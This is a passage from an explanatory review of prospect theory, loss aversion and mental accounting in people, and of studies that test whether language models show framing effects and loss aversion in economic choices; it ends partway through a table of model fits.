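# Mental accounting and reference points in language model economic reasoning

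## Reference points, loss aversion and mental accounts in people

Behavioural economics studies how people's choices about money differ from those of a perfectly consistent decision-maker. People tend to judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting level, called the reference point, and pay less attention to the total wealth it leaves them with. Losses usually matter more to them than gains of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed a formal theory of this pattern in 1979. People also sort money into categories, such as holiday savings, gambling winnings or the week's grocery budget, and treat a dollar in one differently from a dollar in another. The economist Richard Thaler named this mental accounting.

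Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. People now ask them for advice about money and let them act as agents that spend or invest it. Researchers have therefore begun giving the models the same gambles and shopping problems that psychologists once gave students. To judge whether a model chooses as people do, we need to know how people choose, and some of that is less settled than the usual textbook figures suggest.

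### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A coin flip that pays $6 on tails and costs $5 on heads has an expected value of ½ × 6 − ½ × 5, or $0.50. Someone who took the bet a thousand times could expect to end up about $500 ahead.

A rational person need not maximise expected value, so caution alone is not evidence of a bias. Someone who owns $50,000 may well prefer a certain $40,000 to an even chance of $100,000, although the gamble is worth $50,000 on average, because the first $50,000 of new money would change their life more than the second. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, represents such preferences with a utility function u defined over final wealth. The person ranks gambles by their average utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability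 times u(wealth after that outcome). If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk averse. With a logarithmic u, the owner of $50,000 would value the gamble at about $36,600, so taking the certain $40,000 is consistent with the theory.

Caution over small sums is harder to explain this way. Suppose the same logarithmic chooser has wealth W and is offered the coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5. Taking the bet raises average utility if (W + 6)(W − 5) is greater than W², which reduces to W > 30, so anyone with more than $30 should take it. Many people with far more than $30 turn such bets down. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, argued more generally that people weigh losses so much more heavily than gains that neither changes in wealth nor a greater tolerance for risk among richer people can account for it.

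### Prospect theory

Prospect theory starts from changes in wealth where expected utility theory starts from totals. This is reference dependence: the person values an outcome by its distance from the reference point, which counts as zero. The value function then turns that distance, x, into subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

The exponent α is normally a little below 1 and bends the curve, so each extra dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. The step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $1,010 to $1,020. The same bending applies to gains and losses, which makes people cautious with gains and inclined to gamble when every option is a loss. The second parameter, λ, measures loss aversion as the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on equal gains. At λ = 1 there is no loss aversion, and below 1 the chooser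 weighs gains more heavily. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which fits the theory to model choices, notes that λ can be estimated only from mixed gambles, where the chooser could either win or lose.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which overstate small probabilities and understate moderate and large ones. In the 1992 experiment, the median subject valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its expected value.

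Most later work repeats the parameter values from that experiment. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Each student spent three one-hour sessions at a computer, repeatedly choosing between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. The students also answered eight problems of a different kind, six of which involved gambles with both gains and losses. The fitted medians were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

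With those values, a person might refuse the $6/$5 coin flip even though its expected value is +$0.50. The gain of $6 has a value of 6^0.88, about 4.84, and the loss of $5 has a value of −2.25 × 5^0.88, about −9.27. With equal weights of one half, the flip is worth 2.42 − 4.64, or about −2.2. (The decision weights fitted in 1992, about 0.42 for an even chance of a gain and 0.45 for an even chance of a loss, also give −2.2.) Accepting the flip would feel roughly as bad as losing 98 cents. The prize would have to rise from $6 to about $12.60 to make the flip acceptable.

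Prospect theory describes how people value outcomes relative to a reference point, but not how they set that point. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that no formal theory of framing was available. Current wealth is the usual candidate, but an investor may measure gains and losses from the price paid for a share, and the wording of a problem can also change the reference point. Experimenters who report reference dependence therefore have to say which reference point the setup was meant to suggest, and they cannot be sure that subjects adopted it.

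One pair of problems in the 1992 experiment isolates the effect of the reference point. The first flip loses $20 or wins $50. The second loses $50 or wins x, and subjects chose the x that made the two flips equally attractive. The median answer was $112. Subjects therefore wanted $62 more in possible gain to accept $30 more in possible loss, or about two dollars for each dollar. Tversky and Kahneman then raised all the fixed amounts by $70, so that the first flip paid $50 or $120 and the second paid $20 or x. The worse outcome was still $30 lower, but the median answer was now $149, only $29 more than the $120 in the first flip. Subjects asked for less compensation once no outcome was a loss, and $70 of extra wealth can hardly explain the difference.

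### The size of human loss aversion

For a long time, people were more confident in loss aversion than the evidence justified. Collins's *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption* cites the psychologist Eldad Yechiam's point that the 1979 paper argued strongly for loss aversion without reporting an experiment of its own that tested it. The 1992 study did test it, and the answers were consistent. To accept an even chance of losing $25, the median subject required a possible gain of $61; for $100 it was $202, and for $150 it was $280. But the sample was only 25 students, and individual answers were noisy. When a student valued the same gamble in two sessions, the two valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average. The students also received a flat $25 whatever they chose, although Tversky and Kahneman cited evidence that real stakes make little difference in experiments of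 this type. They trusted the qualitative pattern more than the fitted parameters, but later users of their 2.25 estimate have mostly dropped that caution.

Since then, several groups have pooled the published estimates. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017 in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. It found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This seems to settle the value close to the classic estimate of "about 2".

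*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) compares this figure with two lower ones. A meta-analysis of 17 studies of risky choice by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024) estimated λ at 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues. For lotteries in which gains and losses were of equal size and did not come in a fixed order, they found a λ of 1.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion.

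The choice of lotteries matters because many experiments offer larger gains than losses, and people may judge an amount against the other amounts they have just seen. If possible gains run up to $40 and possible losses only up to $20, a $20 loss is the largest possible loss, while a $20 gain is middling. Walasek and Stewart found in earlier experiments that loss aversion appeared with ranges like these and vanished when the two ranges matched. On this view, part of the classic λ comes from the questionnaire. Brown and colleagues, however, found that few features of a study's design were associated with substantial differences in λ. The two results may be compatible if few of the pooled studies used balanced and unordered lotteries, but they suggest different conclusions about how much design matters. Yechiam is also a long-standing critic of loss aversion and is not neutral on the question.

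Critics have also argued that loss aversion appears only when the stakes are large. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* tests this directly and reports significant loss aversion for both small and large stakes, with λ between 1.25 and 1.45. This is evidence against the strongest sceptics, but also against a λ as high as 2.25.

These differences are large enough to reverse a prediction. The table applies each estimate of λ to the $6/$5 coin flip, keeping α at 0.88 and the weights equal. The studies did not all use this form of the value function, so the last column is only an illustration.

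| Source of the estimate | λ | Value of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 25 students | 2.25 | −2.2 |
| Brown and colleagues, 150 articles | 1.96 | −1.6 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 17 studies | 1.31 | −0.3 |
| Yechiam and Zeif, equal-sized gains and losses, no ordering | 1.07 | +0.2 |

A person would decline the bet if their λ were above about 1.17. Someone with Walasek's average λ would narrowly decline it, and someone with Yechiam and Zeif's average would take it.

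Differences in measurement method add to the spread. Yechiam and Tarabeih use a simple method that needs no curve fitting. They offer a series of coin flips in which the possible gain stays at $6 while the possible loss rises. If someone accepts the flip with a $4 loss but refuses the one with a $5 loss, their tipping point lies between the two, so λ is estimated as the average of 6/4 and 6/5, which is 1.35. The method treats the value curve as straight, so λ also includes any ordinary risk aversion. A full prospect-theory fit is meant to separate risk aversion from loss aversion and can give a different λ for the same choices.

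Research on language models has mostly used human estimates of λ from the high end of the range. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* compares models with a human λ of about 2. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark of 2.25, with a range from 2.00 to 2.50, and attributes the figure to choice experiments by Tversky and Kahneman with 300 participants. Their 1992 paper, which reports the estimate of 2.25, had only 25 participants, far fewer than the minimum of 100 that *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters* sets for its own benchmarks. A model with a λ of 1.3 would count as much less loss averse than people under the 2.25 benchmark, but as typical under Walasek's estimate. The defensible summary of the human evidence is that people weigh losses somewhat more than gains in many experiments, with an average λ anywhere from just above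 1 to about 2 depending on the design, which is below 2.25 throughout.

### Mental accounts

Money is fungible, so one dollar is interchangeable with any other, whatever its source or label. A person who always treated money this way would consider only their overall balance. *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (Thaler, 2008; first published in 1985) sets out a theory in which consumers instead group money and purchases into categories and evaluate each category separately. Thaler reviewed the evidence for this theory in 1999.

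The standard illustration is a pair of problems about a theatre ticket. In one, you have bought a $10 ticket and discover on entering the theatre that you have lost it. In the other, you have not bought a ticket yet and discover on arrival that you have lost a $10 bill. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that 46% of respondents would pay $10 to replace the lost ticket, while 88% would pay $10 for a ticket after losing the bill (Collins, *Mental accounting*).

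In both versions, the person at the door is $10 poorer than expected and has to decide whether the play is worth another $10. If money is fungible, the two decisions are the same. Mental accounting explains the gap by where people record the loss. The lost ticket belongs to the account for this evening's play, so a replacement brings the cost of the evening to $20, which seems too much. The lost bill belongs to general cash or to no particular account, so the play still costs $10.

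People also treat money differently depending on where it came from or how they pay. *Mental accounting*, an online reference entry, notes that people are willing to spend more with a credit card than with cash, and that they tend to spend a small inheritance but invest a large one. Mental accounting is closely connected to prospect theory because each account can have its own reference point, so the same $10 loss can be painful in one account and barely noticeable in another. In its background paper for Thaler's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) placed mental accounting alongside his earlier work on the endowment effect, which it related to loss aversion. The endowment effect is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Separate accounts may also explain why gamblers take more risk with winnings than with their own money (the house-money effect),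 and why investors take more risk after a paper loss than after one they have realized (the realization effect).

Most of these demonstrations date from the 1980s and 1990s and used small samples, so a recent, larger replication is useful evidence. Li and Feldman, at the University of Hong Kong, reran 17 of the problems that Thaler had reviewed in 1999. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before any data existed. They recruited 1,007 Americans online and gave each person nine randomly chosen problems, so about 500 people answered each problem. Chambers (2025), who recommended the finished study in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, reported support for 11 problems, mixed results for 3 and no support for 3. He concluded that mental accounting broadly replicates but depends more on context than earlier work implied.

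One problem that did not come out as expected asks whether people would drive 20 minutes to another store to save $5. In the original study, most people would make the trip when the item cost $15 but not when it cost $125, as if the $5 were worth more in a small account. Li and Feldman suggested that $5 may no longer cover the cost of the drive. Barnabas Szaszi, one of the reviewers, found this so plausible that he would not have counted the result as a failed replication. The explanation is hard to dismiss, and it affects anyone who reuses the old wording, since dollar amounts from the 1980s now buy less.

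The results on sunk costs, money already spent that no later choice can recover, were also mixed. In one problem, earlier spending swayed a later decision as predicted, but across the set Li and Feldman concluded that the effect might depend on context. Szaszi replied that everything in psychology depends on context. In the two problems about gambling after a loss, the earlier loss did not make participants seek risk.

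The other reviewer, Féidhlim McGowan, noticed that a higher share of participants than in the original results had answered "indifferent", the answer that fungibility implies. Li and Feldman warned against reading too much into specific differences between their results and the original ones, and McGowan agreed. Still, the human percentages have changed, so a language model that fails to match the 1984 figures may not differ from people today.

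### How developers train language models

Developers build a language model in stages, and human-like choices could originate in different ones. They first train the model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is post-training. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and suitable answers; learning from human feedback, which steers it towards answers that human raters prefer; and reinforcement learning more broadly, which rewards outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. A reasoning model has learned in post-training to work through a problem step by step before it answers, whereas a conversational model answers directly; *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) calls these "thinking" and "non-thinking" models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases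 in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) expected human biases to enter through the original text as well as through the instructions and feedback that people supply later. Testing only the finished model cannot show which of these sources a bias came from.

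## Gains and losses that differ only in wording

The simplest test of reference dependence describes the same payoffs in different ways. Someone who judges options by the final amounts should make the same choice each time. If a new description moves the reference point, the choice may change, which psychologists call a framing effect.

### Two problems with the same final amounts

Kahneman and Tversky used a pair of problems about money in their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a coin flip that pays another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip that loses $1,000 or nothing. In both problems, you end up with $1,500 if you take the certain option and either $1,000 or $2,000 if you take the coin flip.

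| | Sure option | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Receive $1,000, then choose between gains | $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000 |
| Receive $2,000, then choose between losses | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

In both problems, the choice is between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first problem and the coin flip in the second. A utility function over final wealth cannot strictly favour the sure amount in one problem and the flip in the other, so this pattern contradicts expected utility theory.

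Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people discard whatever the options have in common. Both options include the opening payment, so people ignore it and treat what follows as a gain or a loss from zero. The value function is curved, so a gain of 1,000 has less than twice the value of a gain of 500. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 and equal weights, the sure gain has a value of 500^0.88, about 237, and the flip has half of 1,000^0.88, about 218, so the sure gain is more attractive. In the loss problem, the values are negative and multiplied by λ. At λ = 2.25, the sure loss has a value of about −534 and the flip about −491, so the flip is less painful.

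Any other positive λ would give the same ranking, since it multiplies both sides. The test can therefore detect a reference point and a curved value function, but not loss aversion.

In the most famous framing test, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. The outcomes are the same in both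 versions, but the first describes them as lives saved relative to 600 deaths, and the second as deaths relative to none.

The disease problem is a less exact test than the money problem. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. The problem also appears in so many textbooks that a language model may have learned the usual answers along with the question.

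### Twelve models from 2022 to 2024

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave the money problem and fifteen other classic questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eleven of the models came out in 2023 or 2024 and the twelfth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in 2022, so the results describe systems several generations behind the current ones.

Six of the questions concern preferences, such as how much risk to accept or how long to wait for money. The other ten concern beliefs, such as the chance that a fair coin lands tails after landing heads, and have correct answers. Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times, with a moderate setting for randomness. They classified an answer as rational if it followed expected utility theory and the rules of probability, human-like if it matched the typical human departure from them, and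 "other" if it did neither.

On the money problem, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers in all 100 runs. The fourth large model, Llama 3 70B, took the sure option in both problems in all 100 runs. People's answers vary much more. The repetitions show that each model was consistent on this one prompt, not that 100 independent subjects agreed.

Across all the questions, the large models tended to give human-like answers about preferences and rational answers about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions. The corresponding counts were four and eight for Claude 3 Opus, three and eight for GPT-4, and three and five for Llama 3 70B.

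Bini and colleagues also compared each large model with its predecessor and with a smaller model of the same generation. The newer models were about 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a human-like answer on preferences, and about 41 points more likely to give a rational answer on beliefs. The evidence for a similar pattern by size was weaker. Larger models gave fewer rational answers on preferences, by about 32 points, but the corresponding rise in human-like answers, about 21 points, was not statistically significant. The size comparison also treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o is newer and OpenAI has not disclosed its size. There were only six preference questions, so a change on one of them can shift these averages considerably. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised their share of rational answers on preferences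 by only about four points.

The "rational" label on the money problem covers only consistent caution. Bini and colleagues applied it to choosing the sure option in both versions, and they classed choosing the coin flip in both as "other". But every option in both versions has an expected final amount of $1,500, so a chooser who cares only about expected value is indifferent and could give any pair of answers without violating expected utility theory.

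Option order is a more serious difficulty. In the prompt, the coin flip was always option A and the sure amount option B. A model that favoured the letter B would have scored as perfectly rational, so the result for Llama 3 70B is ambiguous. A preference for one letter cannot explain the results for the other three models, which chose B and then A, but both problems appeared in the same request, and the models may have recognised a famous pair. In the human experiments, Kahneman and Tversky varied the order of the problems and reversed the left-right position of the options for some respondents.

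### Advice when the odds stay the same

Three studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models and controlled for more of these problems. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice models give in 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that there will not be one. The model recommends yes, no or uncertain and rates the risk from 1 to 5. Each scenario appeared with success chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Each prompt was a separate request, so a model never saw both versions together.

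The seven models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The recommendation changed category between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini raised the overall rate because its recommendations changed 63% of the time. The other six models ranged from 22% to 33% and averaged about 27%.

Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". Loss wording mostly made the advice more negative: in 1,301 cases the model moved from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording, and in another 681 it moved from yes to uncertain. Together these make up 92% of all the changes. Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings by 0.29 points on average. Three human raters, who did not know which version they were reading, also rated the action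 as riskier under loss wording. Across 140 pairs of answers, they scored the risk of the action as presented at 3.24 under gain wording and 3.51 under loss wording.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes would have happened without any change of wording. To measure how many, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran the gain and loss versions of each three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs of the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. A gain run and a loss run disagreed 34.3% of the time. Random variation therefore accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between gain and loss versions.

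When every prompt was then changed to state both probabilities, 60% and 40%, the rate of category changes fell to 6.7%. This is weaker evidence of a fix than it may seem, because the gain and loss versions now contained the same sentence about the odds, so the remaining disagreement should be roughly what repeated runs produce anyway. When the prompts kept their original wording but added an instruction to base the advice on the underlying probabilities, the rate fell only to 22.8%.

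Results for individual models are less stable than the average. In the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed category more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33% against 23%), but on the 32 conversational scenarios it changed less often (14% against 32%). A ranking of models by their sensitivity to framing would therefore depend on the scenarios and prompt style used.

In these results, loss wording made models less willing to recommend the risky action, whereas in the disease problem it made people more willing to gamble. This is probably because the disease problem describes both options as losses, including the certain one, while the advice prompts describe only the outcome of acting. Mentioning failure therefore makes the action look worse without changing the description of the alternative. The advice depends on wording, but explaining it does not require prospect theory's switch from caution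 with gains to gambling with losses.

Some of this may not be an error. A person who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting that they are worried about it, and a human adviser might reasonably respond to the hint. That could justify small shifts in tone, but it is a less convincing reason for a third of recommendations to change category when the prompts contain no other sign of what the user wants. The wording also mattered most when success was unlikely, with a gap in risk ratings of 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and 0.11 at 80%. Adjusting to a worried user doesn't obviously explain this pattern, although a low chance of success might make the worry more relevant.

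### A sure outcome against a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing*, stayed closer to the disease problem. Their four scenarios put at risk 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of forest. The safe option always keeps one third, and the gamble keeps everything or nothing. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of success in two scenarios and a chance somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two.

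In the original set, the outbreak and the fund appear as gains while the storm and the wildfire appear as losses, so a difference between the two pairs could come from the topic rather than the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand solved this for the models by writing a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite wording. They also randomised the order of the options on every run, so that a preference for one position could not create a gap between the frames.

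The six models, run in November 2026, all answered directly without a reasoning step. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options, or none. The table gives the results for the original and mirrored scenarios, with 120 runs per wording in nearly every cell. The gap is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording.

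| Model | Safe choices with no cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

With no cards, every model was more cautious with gains than with losses, as people usually are. This is better evidence of human-like framing than the result on the money problem, because neither the topic nor a fixed option order can explain it. The gaps are also too large to be explained by random variation. For comparison, the students in 1981 showed a gap of 50 points, measured only on the disease problem.

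The exact figures depend heavily on how the scenarios are worded. Chandramouli and Gernand also wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the same numbers and frame. The gap with no cards varied across the three wordings by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The confidence intervals around the gaps mostly reflect variation between repeated runs of these prompts, so they are a poor guide to the results that new scenarios would produce.

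It is hard to tell from the last two columns whether more information makes models less sensitive to framing, because most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, and the models nearly always opened the card about the worst case. A model that leaned towards the gamble under loss wording therefore received several reasons to choose the safe option, which would shrink the gap even if its sensitivity to framing stayed the same. The cards also describe outcomes as both kept and lost, and the models with no cards answered a differently structured prompt. GPT-4o-mini is an exception under any of these explanations, because its gap was larger with four cards than with none.

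For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". In that scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The models may have recognised the textbook problem, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

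In addition, 198 students at Penn State answered the four original scenarios. When students opened no cards or only one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. This gap of 19 points (before rounding) looks small next to most of the models' gaps, but the two cannot be compared directly because the students never saw the mirrored versions and always saw the gain scenarios first. Many students also opened fewer cards by the end, perhaps from fatigue. There was no clear gap in decisions made after opening two or more cards, but the students chose how many to open, so opening more cards may not be what removed the gap.

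None of the six models reasoned before answering, which may matter because Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found reasoning models largely insensitive to framing in risky choices.

### When the choice stays the same but the probability moves

A study that records only the chosen option can miss a framing effect, because rewording a question can shift a model's probabilities without changing which option is most likely. Such shifts can be seen in Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, because it returns a probability for each option and no text. Jev's choice is the option with the highest probability. TypeSafe AI calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking, and intends other software to act on its output directly.

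For *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of Jev's responses to framing problems in autumn 2026. They used the original framing problem and an edited version, each with gain and loss wording and with the options in both orders. On the original, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of responses under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, so framing had almost no effect on its choices.

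The probabilities changed far more. Loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points. Jev also returns a confidence score, which for two options is twice the higher probability minus one. Under gain wording, confidence was about 90%, so the certain option had a probability of about 95%. Under loss wording, confidence fell to between 16% and 25%, so the certain option had a probability of roughly 60%. It was still the more probable option, so the choice rarely changed. But a program that acts only on probabilities above 80%, and otherwise asks a person, would act under gain wording and ask under loss wording.

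In the edited version, loss wording instead lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points, and Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses. Loss wording shifted choices in the human-like direction only in the well-known problem. This fits the suspicion that models learn the familiar answer to a familiar question, but one original and one edited problem are weak evidence for a general claim.

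Option order affected Jev as well. All 15 of its risky choices in the original problem came when the risky option was listed first. In a different task, Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and a programme that prevented more harm overall. It chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when that programme was listed last, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first. This 34-point change is much larger than the 3-point effect of framing on its choices. Being listed first made Jev more likely to choose the risky option in one task but less likely to choose the more effective programme in the other. An experimenter therefore cannot correct for order by subtracting a fixed preference for the first option, and has to run both orders under both wordings.

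## Whether losses weigh more than gains for language models

Framing tests cannot detect loss aversion. Researchers instead measure λ, the weight a model gives to losses relative to gains, by offering it mixed gambles, which it could win or lose, and finding the point at which it stops accepting them.

### From accepted and refused bets to λ

In the $6 coin flips that Yechiam and Tarabeih use, a model that accepts a $4 loss but refuses a $5 one has a λ between 1.2 and 1.5, so the size of the steps between losses limits the precision of the estimate. A model that maximises expected value accepts any flip with a loss below $6 and is indifferent at exactly $6. If the losses rise a dollar at a time and the model refuses the $6 flip, their method averages 6/5 and 6/6 to give a λ of 1.1, which looks like mild loss aversion but comes entirely from how the model answered the tie.

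Keeping the prize fixed causes another problem: the estimate of λ can depend on the size of the prize even when the model follows the same rule. Imagine a model that accepts a flip only if the gain exceeds the loss by more than $2. With a $6 prize, it accepts a $3 loss and refuses a $4 one, so its λ comes out at 1.75. With a $60 prize, it accepts a $57 loss and refuses a $58 one, so its λ comes out at 1.04.

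*Sparks of Rationality* avoids this by varying both amounts. Its gambles pair every gain from $5 to $14 with every loss from $5 to $14, in several wordings and with the options in random order. The analysis then fits the chance of acceptance to the gain G and the loss L:

P(accept) = logistic(b₀ + b₁G + b₂L)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%. Setting the sum to zero and solving for G therefore gives the gain at which the model is equally likely to accept or refuse:

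G = −b₀/b₁ + λL, where λ = −b₂/b₁

The slope λ is the extra gain the model requires for each extra dollar of possible loss. The constant −b₀/b₁ is the gain it requires even when the possible loss is zero. The imaginary model above has a constant of $2 and a λ of 1, so it is reluctant to gamble but not loss averse.

By this method, the reasoning versions of two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had a λ of about 1 in January 2026. Several models that answered without reasoning gave unstable results. For some, the fit implied that a larger possible loss made them more willing to accept. These models most likely did not follow the task, so a λ calculated from their answers would be meaningless.

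### What can pass for loss aversion

Refusing a mixed gamble usually means taking $0 for certain, so a model that prefers certain outcomes will refuse many of these gambles regardless of how it weighs losses. Choices without losses can help reveal this preference. If a model also chooses a sure $3 over an even chance of $6 or nothing, some of its caution is unrelated to losing money. When a fit has no separate term for a preference for certainty, that preference affects the estimates of the other parameters, and in mixed gambles it tends to raise λ, the loss-aversion parameter.

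The same problem is most extreme when a model refuses every gamble, because there is then no point of indifference and the data show only that λ is higher than the gambles could measure. This happened in *Sparks of Rationality* when the researchers prompted Qwen3 to act out fear. To plot a line anyway, they set its slope about 5% above the highest gain-to-loss ratio the model had refused. That ratio was 2.8 ($14 against $5), so the slope was about 2.9. If the grid had included larger prizes and the model had refused those too, the line would have been steeper.

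The third confound is how consistently a model chooses. No model picks the option it values more every time, so researchers often include a consistency parameter, μ:

P(gamble) = logistic(μ × [value of gamble − value of sure option])

When the choice is between losing S for certain and an even chance of losing L or nothing, the difference in value is λ(S^α − ½L^α), so the formula contains μ and λ only as the product μλ. A model with μ = 1 and λ = 2 would make the same choices between losses as one with μ = 2 and λ = 1. Adding other gambles to the fit only partly solves this problem. Choices between gains help determine μ, but λ then absorbs any difference in consistency between choices about gains and choices about losses.

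*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares four generations of OpenAI models. In its loss trials, the model chose between a certain loss and an even chance of losing more or nothing. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly. This trend is better evidence about the curve of the value function or a general tendency to gamble than about loss aversion, because the two options rank the same way for any positive value of the loss-aversion parameter λ. The study's evidence on loss aversion comes from its 30 mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss.

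### Early tests on GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested the four GPT-3 models then offered by OpenAI on more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Only Davinci, the largest, did better than chance, and it did worse than people. Davinci showed three of the six biases they tested from Kahneman and Tversky's work. Its choices changed between gain and loss wording, it overvalued certainty, and it overweighted differences between small probabilities. Binz and Schulz identified these biases by comparing pairs of problems, which does not give a value for λ, the loss-aversion coefficient.

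Before fitting λ, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested in *LLM economicus?* whether each model could choose coherently. A prompt described one gamble and seven sure amounts, and the model had to accept or reject each amount. A coherent chooser never rejects a sure amount that is better than one it accepts, so it has a single switching point. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met this standard in more than 80% of their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models failed, so a λ for any of them would have described incoherent answers.

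The two GPT-4 models were less loss averse than the students in the 1992 experiment. However, the prompt stated the expected value of every gamble, such as −$95 for a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50. A model could compare each sure amount with that number and look almost free of bias without weighing the gains and losses itself. The result is weak evidence about how GPT-4 would treat a gamble that a user described without giving its expected value.

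### When prospect theory does not fit

Fitting prospect theory to almost any set of choices, including random ones, produces a λ. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how well the theory described each model's choices before they interpreted the parameters. They used 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier experiment with people in Vietnam and asked each model about each pair 256 times. Five open models answered without reasoning. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason but were told not to calculate expected values.

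Wang and colleagues considered a fit reliable if the predicted share of choices was within 20 percentage points of the real share on average and a score called McFadden's R² was at least 0.10. An R² of zero means the theory predicts no better than a coin toss.

| Model | λ | Average error (points) | R² | Reliable fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 33 | 0.09 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 16 | 0.13 | Yes |
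| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 5 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 26 | 0.07 | No |
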